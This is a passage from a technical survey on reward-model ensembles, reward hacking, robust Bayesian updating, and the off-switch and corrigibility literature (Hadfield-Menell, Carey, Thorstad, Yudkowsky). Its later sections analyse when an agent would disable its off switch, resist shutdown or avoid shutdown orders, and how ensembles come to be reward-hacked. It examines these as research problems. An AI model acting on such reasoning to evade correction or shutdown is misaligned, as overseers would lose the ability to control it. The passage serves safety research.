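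They then chose the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt by the members' average score, their lowest score, or their average minus a multiple of their variance. These rules improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the average eventually made the answers worse as the number of candidates grew, but the other two, more cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, even the cautious rules needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

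Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and were less optimistic. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five pretrained models five separate times. On familiar data, the reward models were about equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy in judging summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. An ensemble can therefore reveal uncertainty that an ordinary accuracy test misses.

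The ensemble members have to differ enough for this to work. When a larger reward model was used to score the summaries, those chosen by averaging five members' scores beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time if the members came from different pretraining runs, and 87.3% of the time if they differed only in fine-tuning. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues also had to account for the added constant, which does not affect comparisons. Each member can learn a different constant for each prompt, which would distort the spread of their scores, so the researchers added a training penalty that keeps the scores centred on zero.

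### Errors that every member shares

Even the more varied ensembles failed when all their members shared the same error. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries, and training for factual accuracy made them shorter, with fewer numbers. All the ensemble members scored these changes as improvements.

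Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement gives no warning here. Suppose J members score answers on a common scale, with errors of variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. Then

variance of the average's error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J.

In a five-member ensemble where each member's error has variance σ² = 1, raising the correlation ρ between errors from 0 to 0.8 increases the variance of the average's error from 0.2 to 0.84. It also reduces the expected disagreement between members from 0.8 to 0.16, so the ensemble looks more certain even though it is less accurate.

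Selecting among many answers makes this worse, because the ensemble tends to overrate the winner. If the errors have normal or lighter tails, the ensemble overrates the winner of K candidates by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the error in the ensemble's average. With 32 candidates, this limit is 1.2 when ρ is 0 and 2.4 when ρ is 0.8.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that a designer cannot detect a shared error from the scores alone. If every member overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as if lists really were one point better, so the two possibilities form an equivalence class. The designer needs an outside measure of quality. Comparing the members with one stronger judge is not enough, because that judge's own errors cannot be distinguished from an error all the members share. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve the problem. But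 when Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

Some of the errors that reward models share come from the language models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, even with the same preference data. Mixing model families may help, but *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained on the average judgement of evaluators from four families, with the model itself as one of the evaluators. Its accuracy on school mathematics improved and then fell, while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

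### What newer reward models achieve

*RewardUQ* compared two kinds of ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network, and a Bayesian final layer. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but not all. The starting model mattered more than the method, and larger models tended to be overconfident. All four methods were fairly well calibrated on a standard test, but *RewardUQ* did not train a language model against the rewards, which is where Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles failed.

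Model size may be a problem for ensembles. According to *Position* (2026), Andreas Kirsch reported in 2025 that the differences between ensemble members and the resulting uncertainty estimates collapse in large models. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Still, when choosing among answers to school mathematics problems, five judges picked a correct one 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did, and no more elaborate rule clearly beat their average.

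*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains under a learned reward carry over to the true reward if the two are close on the starting model's answers. Averaging the rewards from an ensemble brings them closer by cancelling the errors that its members do not share. Penalizing disagreement between members is less precise, because a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%, according to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*.

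Fully Bayesian reward models have had some success. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) credits earlier models, based on the Laplace approximation, with reducing over-optimisation when a system picks the best of several answers. The model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* scores each answer on many non-negative features, under a prior that pushes most of them toward zero. The table compares this model with others trained on the same 40,000 comparisons.

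| Reward model | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on an unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| Ensemble | 69.9% | 72.2% |
| Bayesian | 74.2% | 83.6% |

On pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.12 for the Bayesian model and 0.49 for the standard one. In a blind test on 50 prompts, two human experts preferred answers from a language model trained on the Bayesian rewards 51% of the time and the original model's answers 31% of the time. These improvements may come more from using a prior that favors few features than from the Bayesian model's estimates of its uncertainty. These results don't show that the Bayesian model's intervals have the right width.

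### Giving the evidence less weight

If the designer suspects an error but can't correct it, one option is to make the learner less confident. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P_η(r | data) ∝ P(r) × P(data | r)^η

With a weak prior and plenty of data, halving the weight of the evidence (η = 1/2) doubles the posterior variance, which widens every interval by a factor of √2 (about 1.4). The centre doesn't move, because the same reward function still has the highest likelihood.

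Giving the comparisons less weight fixes a posterior whose only fault is that it is too narrow, such as the one based on ten annotators. But for the assistant that values tidied notes at 0.5 instead of 1, halving the weight of 10,000 comparisons only raises the standard deviation from 0.011 to 0.016. For a 95% interval to include the true value of 1, the designer would have to treat the 10,000 comparisons as about 20, and the interval would still be centred on 0.5.

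Grünwald and van Ommen proposed SafeBayes, which chooses η from the data, to fix the failure in their regression experiment. For each candidate η, the learner forecasts each observation in turn, using the tempered posterior from the earlier observations. It scores each forecast by the average loss of the individual hypotheses rather than the loss of their mixture, which was misleadingly low in that experiment. The learner uses the η with the lowest total loss. This worked well in the regression, but it wouldn't help with the tidied notes, because there the wrong value predicts the user's picks perfectly.

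Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, give a different reason for reducing the weight. An ordinary posterior treats the observations as exact draws from one of the hypotheses. A coarsened posterior assumes only that they are within some distance R of such draws:

P(r | distance between ideal and observed data < R)

*Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020), which applies the method to very large sets of cell measurements, notes that the choice of distance determines which errors the learner will tolerate. If the distance is an estimate of KL divergence and R is exponentially distributed with mean 1/α, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with η = α / (α + n). The total weight of the observations therefore never exceeds that of α observations at full weight, however large n is.

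If the assistant with the 70% and 40% hypotheses uses α = 50 and the user's real share is 60%, the odds in favour of the 70% hypothesis level off at about 19 to 1 instead of growing without limit. If the 70% hypothesis is true, they level off at about 9,800 to 1. A learner with a coarsened posterior therefore never becomes fully certain, even when it is right. The designer also has to choose α by judging how wrong the model might be.

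### Leaving room for "none of these"

The designer can also reserve some prior probability, perhaps 1%, for the possibility that no listed hypothesis is right. To apply Bayes' rule, the designer then needs a likelihood for this possibility, and there is no obvious one to use.

The simplest version of the "none of these" hypothesis makes every option equally probable, as if β were 0. This catches only gross failures. If the assistant's user picks the short answer 60% of the time, equal probabilities fit better than the 70% hypothesis, but by only 0.0024 nats per pick. If "none of these" starts at 1% and the two listed hypotheses share the other 99% equally, it needs about 1,600 picks to become as probable as the 70% hypothesis. If the user's real share of short answers is above 60.3%, it never does.

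A more flexible version of "none of these" averages the likelihood over every share of short picks from 0 to 100%. If 240 of 400 picks are short, "none of these" leads the 70% hypothesis by about 10 to 1. If 280 are short, the 70% hypothesis leads by about 860 to 1. The drawback is that real people never match a hypothesis exactly, so with enough data "none of these" will overtake even a hypothesis that is good enough to use.

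Bobu and colleagues fitted part of their likelihood to data. They recorded corrections to features that the robot did or did not know about, and measured how often each kind produced each estimate of β. They also assumed that an unexplained correction changes the known features at random, following a normal distribution around their current values. The robot then scaled each update by the probability that it understood the correction. Someone has to tune the spread of that distribution, because a spread that is much too wide or much too narrow makes the robot treat every correction as one it understands.

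The "none of these" hypothesis has no reward function, so an agent can't calculate the expected reward of an action under it. The designer has to specify what the agent should do instead, such as keeping its earlier estimate or stopping to ask. The hypothesis also doesn't gain probability from an error within an equivalence class, because the listed hypotheses already predict the evidence correctly.

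### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The learner cannot recover a simulated user's rewards | Faulty computation, a bad prior, too little evidence or an equivalence class | Check the intervals over many simulated users, then vary the prior and the kind of evidence |
| A new prior changes the answer despite plenty of data | An equivalence class, or evidence that rarely covers the feature in question | Ask questions that separate the remaining reward functions |
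| Real picks differ from simulated ones on some statistic | A wrong human model or a missing hypothesis | Add the pattern to the model |
| Picks by the same annotator are too alike | Correlated evidence | Model each annotator's taste and recruit more people, or temper the posterior |
| Predictions fail in a new environment | A reward that fitted only the old environment, or a change in how people choose | Measure β in the new environment, then learn from both |
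| Adding a hypothesis moves or widens the posterior | The original space was too small | Keep the addition and check identifiability again |
| β is low under every reward function | A missing feature, a wrong human model or a careless person | Repeat some questions and ask the person what is missing |
| Members of an ensemble disagree | The training data do not settle the score | Collect comparisons of those answers, and score them cautiously until then |
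| An ensemble's reward rises while quality falls | An error that all members share | Use outside measures of quality with independent errors |
| The posterior is narrow and passes every check on familiar evidence | The learner is right, or the error is inside an equivalence class | Collect a different kind of evidence before relying on the answer in a new situation |

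## Deciding when the agent should still ask

An agent that is unsure what a user values has a reason to ask before it acts, because the user may know something it doesn't. That reason weakens as the agent's posterior narrows, even if it narrows around the wrong answer.

### What the agent gains by letting a person decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this reason in a game with one robot, one person and one action. The robot can take the action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to maximize the person's payoff, but it has only a probability distribution over U.

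Without the person's help, the robot does best by acting if its mean estimate of U is positive and switching itself off otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). Now suppose the person knows U and allows the action only if U is positive. Waiting is then worth max(U, 0), so the robot's expected gain from waiting is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain is never negative. If E[U] is positive, the gain equals the probability that the action is harmful times the average harm when it is, because the person would stop the robot in those cases.

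Suppose the robot's distribution for U is normal with a mean of 1. If the standard deviation is 2, the action has a 31% chance of being harmful and an average harm of 1.28 when it is, so the gain from asking is 0.40. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the chance of harm is 2.3%, the average harm is 0.19, and the gain falls to 0.004. Even a small loss of utility from asking, such as the 0.02 per question in the earlier example, would then outweigh the gain. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that asking loses no utility, and *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that minor changes to this and other assumptions can remove the robot's reason to defer.

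### People who make mistakes

The gain is smaller if the person sometimes decides wrongly. Suppose the person chooses between the action and switching off according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1.

| Robot's standard deviation for U | Gain if the person never errs | Gain if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.23 |

The more confident robot estimates that it would do better to disable its off switch. This can be sensible. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But they also prove that a robot with no uncertainty about U should wait only if the person never errs. This result applies to a learner that keeps a single reward function and treats it as certain. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli,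 Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) similarly concludes that a robot learning from the stated preferences of people with limited rationality will stay under their supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what they value.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) distinguishes waiting for a person's decision from asking for information. Suppose an assistant thinks that booking a hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average, and letting a reliable Alice decide is worth 40.5. If there is a probability ε that Alice's answer misrepresents what she wants, letting her decide is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant should book without her approval if ε is above about 1.2%. If the range is −1 to 99 instead, the threshold falls to about 0.01%.

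If listening itself has no downside and the robot can still choose any action after hearing the answer, it never expects to do worse by listening. But it may ignore what it hears. In the table's last case, a refusal would lower the robot's estimate of U only from 1 to 0.83, so it would go ahead anyway. Uncertainty was supposed to make the robot safe even if the designer couldn't specify people's values, but a strange prior can make it dismiss their objections. Neth concludes that the designer still has to worry about the prior.

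### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, raised a more general objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*. An agent that defers because people know more about its goal could do better by learning what they know and acting on it. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer.

Suppose an agent considers three reward functions equally likely. A compromise between them would be worth 4 whichever is right. Shutting down and leaving the work to people, who know which is right, would be worth 6. If those are the only options, the agent should accept shutdown. But if it could keep running, learn the right reward function by watching people, and then achieve 9, it should resist, even while it is still uncertain, because it can foresee that it will learn which is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In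 their game the person's decision is the only source of information, and they note that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those, and then decide.

Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve does not help, because an agent that cannot learn from any observation which reward function is right will act on the average of the candidates, as it would on a single known reward function. If people's behaviour does reveal the right one, the agent can learn it. A Bayesian agent expects to become certain whenever its hypotheses make sufficiently different predictions, so the objection applies whether its prior is good or bad.

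### When the posterior is right

If the agent has learned the right values, it can stop asking about them with little loss. The small gain it calculates from asking is then a fair estimate of how much harm people would prevent. People who make mistakes may do better if they don't have to approve everything.

An agent that knows what the user values may still need to ask about facts. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant knows how much each outcome is worth to a user who wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. Code written for 1.0 does little damage on version 2.0, but code written for 2.0 crashes version 1.0. The best plan is for the assistant to run the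 older code without asking and to ask before running the newer code. This plan is worth 1.75 on average, compared with 1 for always asking. Garber and colleagues also prove that an agent never needs to defer if its information includes everything relevant that the person knows.

### When the posterior is confidently wrong

An agent can't tell that it is wrong by calculating the gain from asking. The assistant that wrongly became certain that a user's notes weren't worth tidying calculates a gain of less than 10⁻⁷⁰, but letting an informed user decide would actually gain 0.3.

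An agent can also ask many questions without asking the one that matters. The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain only about the colour, so it would not ask whether people want the paperclips.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) stud ​ies what happens when the robot's model is wrong. In each round of the simulation, a person orders a robot to take one of 10 actions. Each action has 10 features with random values, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The person knows the weights but sometimes gives a poor order (β = 0.5 in the convention used here). The robot estimates the weights from the orders so far and takes the action that looks best, even if the person ordered a different one.

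If the model is right, a robot that acts on its posterior mean does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and strictly better if the person makes mistakes. The robot obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best. When Milli and colleagues gave the robot irrelevant extra features, it obeyed more than it would have with the right model and still reached the best possible performance. When they left out features that mattered, it obeyed less than it should have and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed.

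If all 10 features are equally important and the robot's model is missing five of them, the robot will earn about 71% of the best possible reward, however precisely it knows the weights of the other five. It should therefore obey anyone whose orders earn more than that.

Milli and colleagues also propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and calculates, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. A robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate should nearly always find that it would have, because some set of weights makes almost any single order the best one. If it often finds that it would not have, its model is probably missing features, and the robot obeys from then on. In the simulation, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when they were not.

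### An error the agent cannot learn about

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) objects that such results depend on the rest of the agent's model being right. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. In Carey's example, a risky option is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the agent considers the two equally likely. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer made a sign error and the agent uses 2 + 52θ instead.

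An agent with the error rates the risky option above both the safe one and a shutdown for every value of θ, so no order can change its choice. In 5% of cases the agent has the error and θ is 1, which leads to a loss of 50. Those cases alone lower the average result by 2.5, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so no strategy gives the person a positive expected result. This can happen even if the agent learns θ correctly, because the error is in the formula that turns θ into a reward, and the agent has no uncertainty about that formula.

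If the programmers hard-code the agent to obey a shutdown order, the person can request the safe option and shut the agent down if it does anything else. This earns 1 when the formula is right and 0 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.9. However, a faulty agent that can avoid situations where the shutdown order works will do so.

Carey also describes an error that Milli and colleagues' check would miss. If the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the robot always performs the bad one, it will predict every order perfectly, pass the check and then perform the bad action indefinitely.

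### How much a request to stop can change

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is less worried about catastrophes of this kind. An urgent request to stop is evidence that something terrible may happen, and an agent that takes this evidence into account will often want to stop. An agent may also value respecting people's requests as an end in itself. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would like to eat something unpleasant but drops it when told to.

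Suppose an agent thinks its plan has a 0.1% chance of causing a loss of 100 and is otherwise worth 1. It expects people to ask it to stop 95% of the time if the plan is harmful and 5% of the time if it isn't. A request raises the probability of harm to 1.9%, which makes the plan's expected value negative, so the agent stops. This supports Thorstad's argument. But if the agent had started with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the request would have raised it only to about 0.002%, and the agent would have continued. Under Carey's sign error, no value of θ makes the plan harmful, so requests have no effect.

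*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. Two of the conditions are that people never request a shutdown they don't need and that the agent knows what people have observed, and designers may not be able to rely on either.

### A penalty that ignores the posterior

One way to keep a confident agent asking is to penalise it for acting without approval, by an amount that doesn't depend on its beliefs. With a penalty of 0.5, the robot that expected to lose 0.23 by waiting would expect to gain 0.27.

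A fixed penalty fails if the agent expects a larger reward for going ahead. Carey's faulty agent values the risky option at 28 on average, and at 54 if it becomes sure that θ is 1. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give a shutdown instruction lexical priority, so any act that obeys it ranks above any that doesn't, however well the latter performs the task. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* similarly ranks deference first among five separate goals and performing the task last.

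This approach assumes that the agent can recognise an instruction and knows what counts as obeying it. The designer also has to set the priority by hand, because a priority learned from people would be one more reward that the posterior could be wrong about. If the priority is absolute, even a one-in-a-million difference in the chance of obeying outweighs everything about the task. The agent might then spend most of its effort making sure it could receive instructions.

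### A commitment to consult

The designer can instead remove the decision from the agent's reward calculation. Carey suggests a small, carefully verified piece of software that watches for shutdown commands and overrides everything else. This assumes that the module works even if the rest of the system is faulty, and that the agent has no incentive to remove or avoid it. Checking one small module should be easier than checking an entire prior and reward function, but whether the agent has an incentive to remove or avoid the module still depends on its goals.

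An agent that consults people about every action also gives up the benefit that Milli and colleagues found when a robot with a good model corrects people's mistakes. Thorstad warns more generally that safety measures can reduce performance. For example, training agents to have no preference about how long they run can make them pass up large benefits that take longer to achieve. A designer could limit the loss by requiring approval only for actions that people can't undo, but something other than the agent's reward estimate would have to identify those actions.

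### Leaving open what the evidence cannot settle

An agent will also keep asking if its posterior stays wide wherever the evidence is ambiguous. In the earlier choice between a brief answer full of jargon and an alternative worth 0.7, the assistant knew only the sum of the values the user placed on brevity and plain language. If both prior variances are 1, it calculates that letting an informed user decide would gain 0.16, and seeing more choices of the same kind as before will not reduce this gain. If the prior variance for plain language is 0.01 instead, the calculated gain is almost zero.

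The designer should not add uncertainty everywhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the correct posterior, and that extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful. Benavoli and colleagues add that people need a way to say that they can't compare two options. If they have to pick one, they may pick differently each time, and the robot will interpret the inconsistency as unreliable judgement.

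This approach assumes that the hypothesis space contains the competing explanations and that someone can say which is right. If nobody can, the agent will average over them, as Yudkowsky argues. Otherwise, it will stop asking once it has the answer, which does no harm if the answer is right. But an assistant with no hypothesis about jargon would never see a reason to ask about it, so it would still need a penalty or a commitment that doesn't depend on its posterior.
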